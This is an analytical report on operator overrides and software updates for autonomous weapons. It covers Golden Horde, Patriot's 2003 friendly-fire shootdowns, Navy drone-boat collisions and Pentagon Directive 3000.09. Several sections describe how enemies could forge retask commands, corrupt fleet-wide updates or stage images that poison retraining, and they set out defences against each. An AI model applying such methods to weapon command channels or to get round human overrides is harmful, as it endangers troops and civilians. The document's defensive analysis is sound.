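Some of the work continued. Defense Daily's *EpiSci ‘Best in Class’ in Golden Horde Colosseum, DIU Says* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit called software from EpiSys Science the "best in class" in the Colosseum. By May 2024, an Air Force office had selected the company's technology for networked aircraft. The unit's annual report, quoted by Defense Daily, describes software that commands large numbers of aircraft and weapons and reacts to "losses in forces" as they happen. AFRL's flights did not demonstrate this ability, and a selection announcement does not show that the software has it.

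### Changing robots between engagements

When an enemy does something the planners did not foresee and the playbook has no suitable play, somebody has to change the robot itself. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, West, Keene and colleagues call this adaptability and distinguish it from flexibility, which means choosing from a fixed set of options. By that standard, the Golden Horde bombs were flexible but not adaptable. West and colleagues consider adaptation during combat unrealistic with current technology, so they concentrate on the hours or days between engagements.

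They want armies to be able to change most of what determines a robot's behaviour. The table gives examples from the article and shows who might make each change.

| What changes | Example | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition software | Retraining a drone to recognise a new enemy uniform | Digital specialists, with help from researchers |
| Equipment | Replacing a radio that the enemy can jam | Technicians |
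| Settings | Moving a jammer to the frequency that enemy drones now use | Operators |
| Priorities | Telling a robot that clears routes to favour speed over stealth | Operators |

Changes to a robot's priorities resemble the orders officers give to people. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe the human role moving from control towards command as machines gain autonomy. A commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leave the method to the machine. Such an order can be short, which suits a poor communications link, but it is harder to check than a set of coordinates because the robot has to interpret it. A commander can see at once on a map whether new coordinates fall on a hospital, but an order to accept more risk could have many effects.

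West and colleagues propose a dedicated support unit of AI technicians, robotics engineers and software specialists that could deploy with the troops. The unit would test each change in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, before loading it onto working robots. Commanders would approve boundaries in advance, such as permitted types of model and ranges of settings, so that the unit would not need full recertification for every change. Producing, checking and installing an update should take 24 to 72 hours.

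West and colleagues say that the Australian Defence Force does not yet have a unit or trained specialists for the work they propose, and that updates usually have to go through the manufacturer or the procurement system. There is a working precedent in electronic warfare, where a joint unit routinely sends aircraft new data files so they can recognise new radar signals. But changing a list of known signals is a narrower task than changing how a robot behaves, and probably easier to check.

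If an enemy changes its camouflage every ten days and updating the drones takes three, the drones are out of date roughly 30% of the time. A one-day update reduces this to 10%, while a two-week update always arrives after the camouflage has changed again.

The best-known pressure for such speed comes from Ukraine. According to West and colleagues, Russian troops began using camouflage and decoys in mid-2022 that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer programmers, who retrained the software and issued a patch "within days". This suggests that the proposed cycle is realistic, but the account is brief and second-hand, with no figures for how many drones received the patch or how much better they performed. The article also describes a NATO exercise in which technicians restored contact with jammed ground robots by fitting new radios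 and an optical link overnight. Neither example involved much formal checking, and West and colleagues warn that improvised changes can leave a force with robots that behave differently from one another.

Frequent updates also create more chances for the kind of mistake that spoiled the first Golden Horde drop. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of software loads contain a serious error. A force that updates its robots once a month would have about an 11% chance of at least one bad load in a year. With daily updates, which West and colleagues consider possible, the chance would be about 97%. A force that updates every day has to catch errors before they reach a working robot, and be able to restore the previous version quickly when it misses one.

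### What an enemy could do with the same channels

A false retask command can send a weapon against friendly troops or civilians, and the operator may not notice. In the last Golden Horde test, a ground station outside the group sent a message that redirected the bombs, so a forged message could in principle redirect them too.

An update channel is even more dangerous, because one message can reach every robot that uses the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mission carries a 0.002 chance of a false retask command that does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.1 units per mission. If an enemy has a 0.0001 chance of corrupting an update that goes to 200 drones, and each drone then does 50 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.0 unit per update. That is ten times as much, although the attack is 20 times less likely to succeed. A malicious update could also stay hidden for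 months and take effect on a day the enemy chooses.

The enemy can mislead software that learns, as it could with a defence agent on a truck, so it may not need access to the channel. The software is retrained on images and records from the battlefield, where the enemy controls much of what the robots' cameras capture. If Russian troops had known that Ukrainian volunteers would retrain the drones on pictures of Russian camouflage, the troops could have shown the cameras misleading examples.

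The supplier can hold this kind of power too. Several European governments worried about this in March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Press reports suggested that Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that "there is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025), and Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that one was possible (The War Zone, *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* cites a similar assurance from Switzerland's defence ministry, though the company makes the aircraft and has an interest in the answer. A spokesman for the German contractor Hensoldt called the switch "more than just a rumor" but offered no public proof, and said it would be easier to ground the jets through their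 mission planning system (SOFX, *Europe urged to reconsider F-35 purchase from US over kill switch fears*). In Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), a critic named Wheeler argued that delayed updates could make a whole fleet inoperable. That worry is more convincing because the supplier would need no secret device and could simply stop sending updates that the buyer depends on.

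Robots that need new software every few days would depend on their suppliers even more than fighter aircraft do. West and colleagues therefore want the armed forces to control the tools for making updates and to refuse designs that only the manufacturer can change. This would protect a buyer if a supplier withdrew its help, but it would also put the tools in more places, where more people could steal or misuse them.

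### Approved lists, signatures and a second person

A list of approved targets limits what a false retask command can do. If a bomb accepts only targets its planners have already approved, a forger can send it to the wrong military site but not to a friendly headquarters. In the formula from the first section, the list reduces *K*, the harm from a false activation, even if a false activation remains just as likely.

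For example, suppose a new target appears on 2% of missions (*m*), a retask command reaches the bomb 80% of the time (*s*), and hitting the new target prevents 20 units of harm (*H*). The command then prevents an expected 0.32 units of harm per mission. If the chance of a false command is 0.002 and a forger can choose any coordinates, with *K* at 500, the expected harm is 1.0, which outweighs the benefit. If the list cuts *K* to 50, the expected harm falls to 0.1. The list may also exclude half of the new targets, but the remaining benefit of 0.16 would still exceed the harm.

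Golden Horde's rules provided some protection of this kind, because the bombs could engage only targets or target groups selected during planning. In the last test, however, the ground station sent a "new" target, and AFRL's accounts don't make clear whether it came from an approved group. If it did, the limit still held. If the station could add any coordinates, the list would not stop an attacker who could imitate the station.

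An enemy who understands the rules for choosing targets from a list can exploit even a strict one. If the bombs in the first test had ranked GPS jammers above everything else, the enemy could have used a cheap jammer in an empty field to draw them away from more valuable targets. Planners can reduce this risk by limiting how many weapons may respond to any one type of signal.

Digital signatures usually protect software updates. The developer signs the software with a private key, and each robot checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the software since it was signed. An enemy who captures a drone and extracts its public key cannot use it to forge an update, whereas a stop code shared by the whole fleet would be useful immediately. The robot should also reject older versions, or the enemy could reinstall genuine software with a known flaw. A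 version number can prevent this, much as the counter in an encrypted termination message prevents reuse of an old message.

A signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is correct. The faulty Golden Horde load would presumably have passed a signature check, because it came from the programme's own team. A model trained on images the enemy had staged would also pass.

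Fast adaptation also makes the private key harder to protect. A key in a guarded building at home is relatively safe, but using it may add days to each update. A support unit near the front could sign updates much faster, but with a greater risk of capture or intrusion. One compromise is to give the unit a key that robots accept only for changes within approved boundaries, such as new images of enemy vehicles or a different radio frequency. Changes to the steering software or the rules on targets would still need the key at home. The robot has to enforce this limit in software that the field unit cannot change.

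Requiring two people to approve an update protects against a single traitor or stolen password. If an enemy has a 1% chance of controlling each person's account, and those chances are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.01%. They are not independent if both people use the same compromised computer, which could show them a clean file and send a different one. Giving them separate machines helps, as does having one person test the update and the other check that the file being sent is the one that passed.

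The second approval adds little delay when an update takes a day or more anyway. It is less suitable for a retask command to a bomb that will land within minutes. If each approver is available in time on 95% of occasions, both are available on only about 90%, and their discussion uses up some of the few minutes left. It would be better for two people to approve the target list before the flight and one person to choose from it once the bomb is in the air. A drone that can circle for an hour allows more time, so two people could reasonably approve a target that is not on its list.

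Sending the update to a few robots first gives further protection against both mistakes and sabotage. If ten of the 200 drones receive it a day early, a fault that appears that day affects only those ten, though the other 190 stay out of date for an extra day. An early trial will not expose malicious code set to activate later, so somebody who did not write the software should also inspect it.

### Could delegated adaptation make command more fragile?

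All these safeguards assume that people can foresee which changes are acceptable. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, argue that handing command decisions to AI could create a "fragility trap", in which a force performs better in ordinary conditions but becomes more likely to fail catastrophically. An AI system learns a simplified model of war from past or simulated events. It makes quick, accurate decisions while events resemble that model, so commanders delegate more to it. When the enemy does something new, the system may not recognise the change, and so keeps making quick decisions that are now wrong.

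Simpson and colleagues do not think faster updates solve the problem, because a force can keep updating a model that leaves out something important, and each version will then be wrong in the same way. Simulated wars do not necessarily help, because their designers build in their own assumptions about how the enemy will fight. They compare the danger to stock market "flash crashes", in which automated trading moved too quickly for people to intervene. Two highly automated armies might escalate a conflict in a similar way.

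The argument is strongest for decisions that nobody can reverse. Suppose software makes 200 reassignments a day and gets 99% of them right. The two daily mistakes hardly matter if the drones are watching roads, since a commander can send them back, but two mistaken attacks a day could start or widen a war. Simpson and colleagues similarly accept full AI control for defence against a volley of hypersonic missiles, where waiting could be disastrous, but think that a decision to launch such missiles needs human judgement about the wider context.

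They are also writing about command of a whole theatre of war and explicitly set aside the control of single vehicles and small units. Their objection therefore does not rule out letting six Golden Horde bombs choose from a playbook, or updating a drone's camera software overnight. It becomes more relevant as the number of robots grows, because many small reassignments can add up to a change of strategy that no commander ordered. For instance, if every drone that detects a jammer moves towards it, an enemy could use a few jammers to pull a whole force to one side of the front.

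Simpson and colleagues criticize armed forces for concentrating on fast response and neglecting other parts of agility, such as resilience and having several ways to do a job. This isn't really an argument against agility as Alberts defines it. They recommend dividing decisions between people and machines according to how bad a failure would be, and exposing the system to small shocks so that it can learn from them. A unit could create such shocks in training by jamming its own relay drone or feeding its robots a false report of a loss.

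NATO found that two well-chosen ways of commanding are nearly as good as several. This suggests a practical arrangement in which robots normally reassign themselves within approved limits, and a commander switches them to human orders when events stop making sense. The commander would need to notice the problem, and Alberts warns that staffs often believe they are commanding in one way when they have drifted into another. The force would also need enough trained operators and working links to take over, and a shortage of both may be why it automated the work.

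## Operators who had an override: Patriot in 2003 and the US Navy's drone boats in 2025

A commander who can override a machine still has to notice the problem and act in time. In 2003, US Army crews had a way to stop the Patriot missiles that killed three friendly airmen in two incidents, but did not use it. In 2025, US Navy tests showed that a drone boat can be dangerous even after it has stopped.

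Neither case involved a proven cyberattack, so both are useful evidence of how operators cope when nobody is tampering with their equipment. They do not show how often an override would fail if an enemy were also falsifying the display or blocking commands.

### How a Patriot crew can stop a shot

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies it, and a crew in a control station oversees the launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

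Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are harder to tell apart and many are friendly aircraft. Hawley complains that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use this mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on automatic mode.

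### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Late that evening, two British Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had begun its descent and was just below 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

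The inquiry's summary does not name the operating mode. It describes the battery as "autonomous", but only in the sense that the crew were working apart from their headquarters. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode, but Hawley links both shootings to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The crew could have intervened in either mode, by withholding consent in semi-automatic or halting the engagement in automatic. Even a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

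The crew had little reason to wait. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

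The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for a broken IFF but did not know they needed it.

US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had acted within their procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). To use the override, they would have had to disregard their training and their display while a missile appeared to be heading for them.

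### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Commanders responded to the Tornado shooting by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, in effect applying a stop command in advance. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Hawley, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later blamed on electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the non-existent missile and found Lieutenant Nathan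 White's F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official version. In Central Command's summary, two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

The two accounts differ on whether headquarters meant to fire. Hawley's account is more convincing about why the display was wrong, because the official summary did not explain how operators could have mistaken a plane for a much faster missile. Agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A second radar is a good check on random errors in the first, but it is much less useful if the same interference affects both.

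The crews had very little time. The second battery detected the supposed missile seconds after the first, and Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for a battery to ask the Air Force for permission. Leaving the launchers on standby would have prevented the shot. After launch, the director could still have aborted the Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had no obvious reason to abort an attack on what they believed was a ballistic missile. Central Command told the Post it had decided against disciplinary action.

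This was a missed activation even though nothing was wrong with the abort command. The standby arrangement had also created a new danger, because an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire.

### Why crews trusted the display

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

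At that ratio, even a rare mistake matters. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units, as Hawley points out in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). A crew could watch the system classify friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still face a nearly one-in-five chance that a given shot was a mistake.

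The automation also did its main job well. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring slow approval for every shot might have let some through. The board still recommended more operator oversight and control, because it expected future wars to involve attacks by aircraft and missiles at the same time.

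Extra control is useful only if operators are alert enough to use it. In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, and that someone who has not been controlling it takes longer to notice trouble and respond.

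Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory identified two underlying causes. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the rest, and the crews then relied too much on the automation. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, because the problem came from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Hawley had warned about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the 1991 war, the Army nevertheless reduced operator training and the experience level of crews.

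A better-informed person could sometimes catch an error. The Register (2004) quotes an account in which a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a control station shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The representative had presumably recognised a false target that the crew believed was real. This is only an anecdote, but it fits a CBS-11 News (2004) finding that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The CBS-11 reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery.

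Better equipment alone would not have helped much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator notices a mistake 20% of the time and decides in time in half of those cases, and that the link and the machine each work 95% of the time. The override then works 9% of the time. A perfect link and machine would raise that to 10%, while an operator who noticed 60% of mistakes would raise it to 27%.

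### What changed after the shootings

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order removed the risk of another mistake, but also much of the protection against ballistic missiles, since permission might come too late. The units launched nothing more during the campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles arrived.

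The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as standby, but an operator no longer has to change the launchers' status to allow a shot. If it had existed on 2 April, the director could have brought the launchers to ready without authorising anyone to fire. But Weapon Safe does not show whether the target is real, so a crew that trusted the display, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did, would still have consented.

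Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those in Iraq and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team also worked with the Air Defense School on a demonstration course based on deliberate practice, in which experts coach crews through difficult cases. They tried it with soldiers from a working Patriot unit and judged the results positive. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

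The Army's personnel system makes this harder. According to the Armed Forces Journal article, operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, and the Army often reassigns them before then. In 2017, Hawley wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events did not follow the script.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air defence system with similar automation, and finds that an organisation's training, procedures and policies affect how much its operators over-trust a machine. A force that buys a system with a good override therefore cannot assume that it will get the same results as the previous owner.

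### Drone boats that stopped and one that sped up

The Patriot crews needed to stop a weapon within a minute. The faults in the Navy's drone boats were less dramatic, but they show that stopping is not always safe.

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. Jeans reported for Reuters in August that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video in which one boat is motionless while the other approaches at high speed.

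In a test a few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, according to the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in November that drone boats in another Navy test that year had rejected their operators' inputs and stopped.

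TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reports that Reuters blamed software and communication failures, with human error also contributing. The Pentagon remained committed to the billion-dollar programme. The video is strong evidence that the collision happened, but the explanation of its cause comes from people familiar with the programme, and footage of the outside of a boat cannot confirm it.

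The collision shows why an operator may need to stop a different machine from the one that has failed. If two boats are travelling in line at 30 knots, 200 metres apart, and the leading boat stops dead, the other reaches it in about 13 seconds. If the operator takes five seconds to notice and another five to send a stop command, the second boat has covered 154 metres and has only 46 left in which to stop or turn. An operator who is busy restarting the stalled boat may not notice the approaching one.

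Supervising more boats makes this worse. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), an Army Research Laboratory review, describes operator workload using neglect time, which is how long a machine can run without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each boat can run for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person could in principle supervise seven. But if three boats fail at once, the third waits 20 seconds, and at 30 knots it travels about 310 metres in that time. Barnes and colleagues warn that these measures are useful only when an operator can schedule attention predictably, which combat often prevents.

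A stalled boat could automatically warn its neighbours so that they steer around it without waiting for a person. But an enemy might forge these warnings to disrupt the whole group. The neighbours should therefore slow down and check their own sensors, because if every warning made them all stop, one false message could halt the fleet.

A boat under tow needs different protection, because an operator on shore could hardly have sent a stop command before the support boat capsized. A physical lock that the crew engaged before attaching the tow line would have been much safer than relying on software to keep the drone boat's engine idle. A hardwired cut-off also suits a boat better than a helicopter, because a boat floats without power.

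Stopping a boat after it rejects a command is sensible when the operator's intent is unclear. This prevents a doubtful order from sending the boat somewhere dangerous, but leaves it adrift until someone restores control or tows it away. A drifting boat could block other vessels in a harbour, or an enemy could capture it near their coast.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots dependable, argues that no response is safe for every machine. A robot that is balancing or carrying a load can cause harm if it stops immediately. The survey recommends choosing the response with the least risk for the task. For a drone boat in a group, this might mean slowing down, moving out of the others' path, showing a warning light and then cutting the engine. But a boat heading for a swimmer should cut its engine first.

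### Giving operators a usable override

The same survey warns that human intervention offers little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority but lacked information, and the operators in the boat collision had little time. Designers can deal with some of these problems before anyone has to use the override.

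Warning time has to cover the whole human response. If a Patriot crew needs 20 seconds to notice a doubtful track, 30 to check it with another unit and five to act, a one-minute warning leaves only five seconds to spare, and a ten-second delay in the alert would leave the crew too little time. Some missile defences fire automatically unless an operator overrides them before a critical moment. This is reasonable during a heavy attack, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down saw no reason to object before time ran out. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly and the suspected missile threatens only one battery, holding fire may be the better default.

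The display should show who or what is in control and what the next command will do. A warning that returning a launcher to ready would cause it to fire might have prevented the launch on 2 April. Such a warning works best if it appears only when it matters, because operators soon learn to dismiss a message they see every few minutes.

Controlled experiments suggest that a brief explanation helps too. In one set of simulations using a research system called RoboLeader, operators supervised a convoy that included a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle. A software agent suggested route changes, and the researchers varied how much of its reasoning the operators could see. Barnes and colleagues report that short text explanations helped operators avoid relying on the agent when they should not, but superfluous information hurt their performance.

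Rejecting a bad route is easier than vetoing a missile launch with seconds left, so the result may not fully apply to Patriot. But it supports telling a crew why the computer has classified an object as a missile. A message such as "steep descent, no IFF reply" would have shown the crew that fired on the Tornado how weak the evidence was. People's gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention also affected how well they worked with RoboLeader, which suggests that some operators will need more training than others.

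*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers designers a broader checklist. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, US aviation rules and robot safety standards, into six categories with 21 subcategories. The table applies the six categories to the Patriot and drone boat cases.

| Category | Example of a requirement for these cases |
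|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Show whether each battery is in automatic mode |
| Control and coordination | Let a person authorise a boat's restart after a failure |
| Communication and decision support | Alert the crew when a classification rests on weak evidence |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Move a failing boat out of the others' path before it stops |
| Team performance monitoring | Detect an operator who is tired or has too many boats to watch |
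| Team capabilities and authority | Build in a stop command that the autonomy cannot refuse |

Mavridou and colleagues then tested the categories on another 448 requirements and could place 412 (92%). That is good evidence that the list covers most of what engineers already ask for, but it does not show that a system meeting every requirement would have a reliable override. The taxonomy's sources are also mainly civilian, so they may cover enemy tampering with displays and commands less thoroughly. Pentagon policy separately requires understandable controls for weapons with autonomous functions.

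Operators also need to practise taking over. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases instead of rote drills, although simulators cannot easily reproduce the extreme situations in which an override matters most. Training for a Patriot crew should include enough false alarms that the crew routinely questions the display. If only one alarm in 200 is false, the crew will learn to fire every time, but if half are false, it may hesitate when a real missile is approaching.

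A good exercise would also vary the failure. One day the display might show a missile that does not exist, and another day jamming might block the abort command. The crew would then have to work out whether to distrust the target, the link or both. Neither the Patriot crews nor the boat operators are known to have faced that problem.

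## What the rules require: the Pentagon directive and the UN talks

The Patriot crews could veto a shot because engineers had built in a way to do it. The main US rules on such controls are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require every weapon to have an override that works after launch. Countries have also discussed international rules at the United Nations for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

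### Which weapons the directive covers

The first edition, Department of Defense (2012), lasted ten years, and a 2017 change only updated titles and references. The current public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Breaking Defense, the rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through approvals, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

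The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

| Class | Who selects the target | Does the definition include an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, operators can intervene and end an attack |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | No |

A drone with last-stretch guidance is semi-autonomous under these definitions because its operator marks the target. A "fire and forget" missile is also semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it after launch. Patriot in automatic mode fits the second class. A drone that searches for any propane tank, as the one that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently did, belongs in the third class, because an operator who chooses only a general type of object has not selected a target.

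The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as the RQ-170 surveillance drone, however autonomous they are. An enemy can exploit their overrides too.

### Human judgement and stopping an attack

Every weapon the directive covers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgement by choosing the target, the area and the moment of launch, so the phrase does not by itself require anyone to watch the attack.

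Under other provisions, a weapon must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. They must also show the system's status and give clear guidance, such as which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A display built to that standard might have warned the Patriot director in 2003 that bringing the launchers to ready would cause one to fire.

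The definition of operator-supervised weapons also requires that operators be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed. A stop command that runs only through the weapon's main computer would not meet this standard if that computer failed. Designers therefore have good reason to use a separate cut-off or a protected command path like the Little Bird's.

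The Pentagon directive gives developers an incentive to include an override in some defensive weapons. Most autonomous weapons need review and approval by three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. An attack drone that selects its own targets needs the review even if its stop command works reliably.

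Under the 2012 edition, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not allowed to begin selecting targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for lost communications, but a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

### Missed and false activation

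Designers must provide safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and human controls in proportion to the possible consequences of unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties. An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit, and a missed activation can allow one to continue. Interference includes a false activation by an enemy who forges a command. The directive's 2012 edition referred to losing control of a system to unauthorised parties. The newer term, "interfering", is broader because an enemy can jam a weapon without gaining control of it.

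The directive also defines failure broadly, to include human error and software faults as well as jamming, spoofing, cyberattacks and tampering by suppliers.

Designers therefore have to guard against both missed and false activations, but the directive has no rule for balancing the two. It sets no minimum probability that an override will work and no maximum probability of a false activation.

With the invented figures used for the Global Hawk, encryption was worth having only if it lowered the override's chance of working by less than 9.5 percentage points. Near that threshold, a safety officer would probably prefer the unencrypted design, while a commander facing skilled hackers would probably prefer the encrypted one. Either could defend that choice under the directive.

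The glossary is clearer about the trade-off between safety and the mission. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets", so a weapon that aborts at the slightest doubt would not satisfy it. The definition also focuses on attacks that should not have happened. If an enemy used a stolen code to make 500 drones land, the false activation would be disastrous but would involve no unintended engagement. The requirement to resist interference would still apply.

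Some vagueness is reasonable, because the same directive covers a missile battery with seconds to react and a drone that can circle for an hour. A senior official oversees how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set. But the directive contains no figures, so an outsider cannot tell from it how many false activations the Pentagon would accept in exchange for a more dependable override.

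### Cyber survivability and new software

Cyber survivability broadly means that a weapon can prevent many cyberattacks, keep working through others and recover afterwards. The armed services must design weapons with this ability and test them repeatedly to verify that they are "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace". Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the senior officials reviewing it must confirm that it has these protections.

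The directive refers to other Pentagon instructions and manuals for the detailed requirements. It does not specify how quickly a weapon must recover or whether its operator must keep control during an attack. It therefore does not rule out the problem with the Army's truck measurements, in which a vehicle could score well even if it didn't follow its driver's commands.

For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that the autonomy software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and reviewers must see evidence that programmers can correct unintended behaviour in time. These rules in effect require one kind of dynamic repurposing and an update channel that an enemy may try to use.

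An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Adding new pictures of enemy camouflage probably would not require one, but teaching a drone that hunts radars to attack trucks might. Two rounds of senior approval would hardly fit into the 24 to 72 hours West and colleagues want an update to take, so fast adaptation would have to stay within limits officials had already approved.

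### The "governable" principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. Under the "governable" principle, designers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must provide "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

This is the Pentagon's most general statement in favour of an override, but it does not specify who or what deactivates the system. A person could send a stop command, or onboard software could end the attack. "Deployed systems" could mean either a drone already in the air or a type of drone in service, which a commander can ground without a radio link.

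Either way, somebody or something has to notice the unintended behaviour. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects about later guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials from four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines.

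The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these gaps are. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

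### Waivers and the 2026 presidential order

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still meet the general design requirements, but three senior officials no longer have to check that it does.

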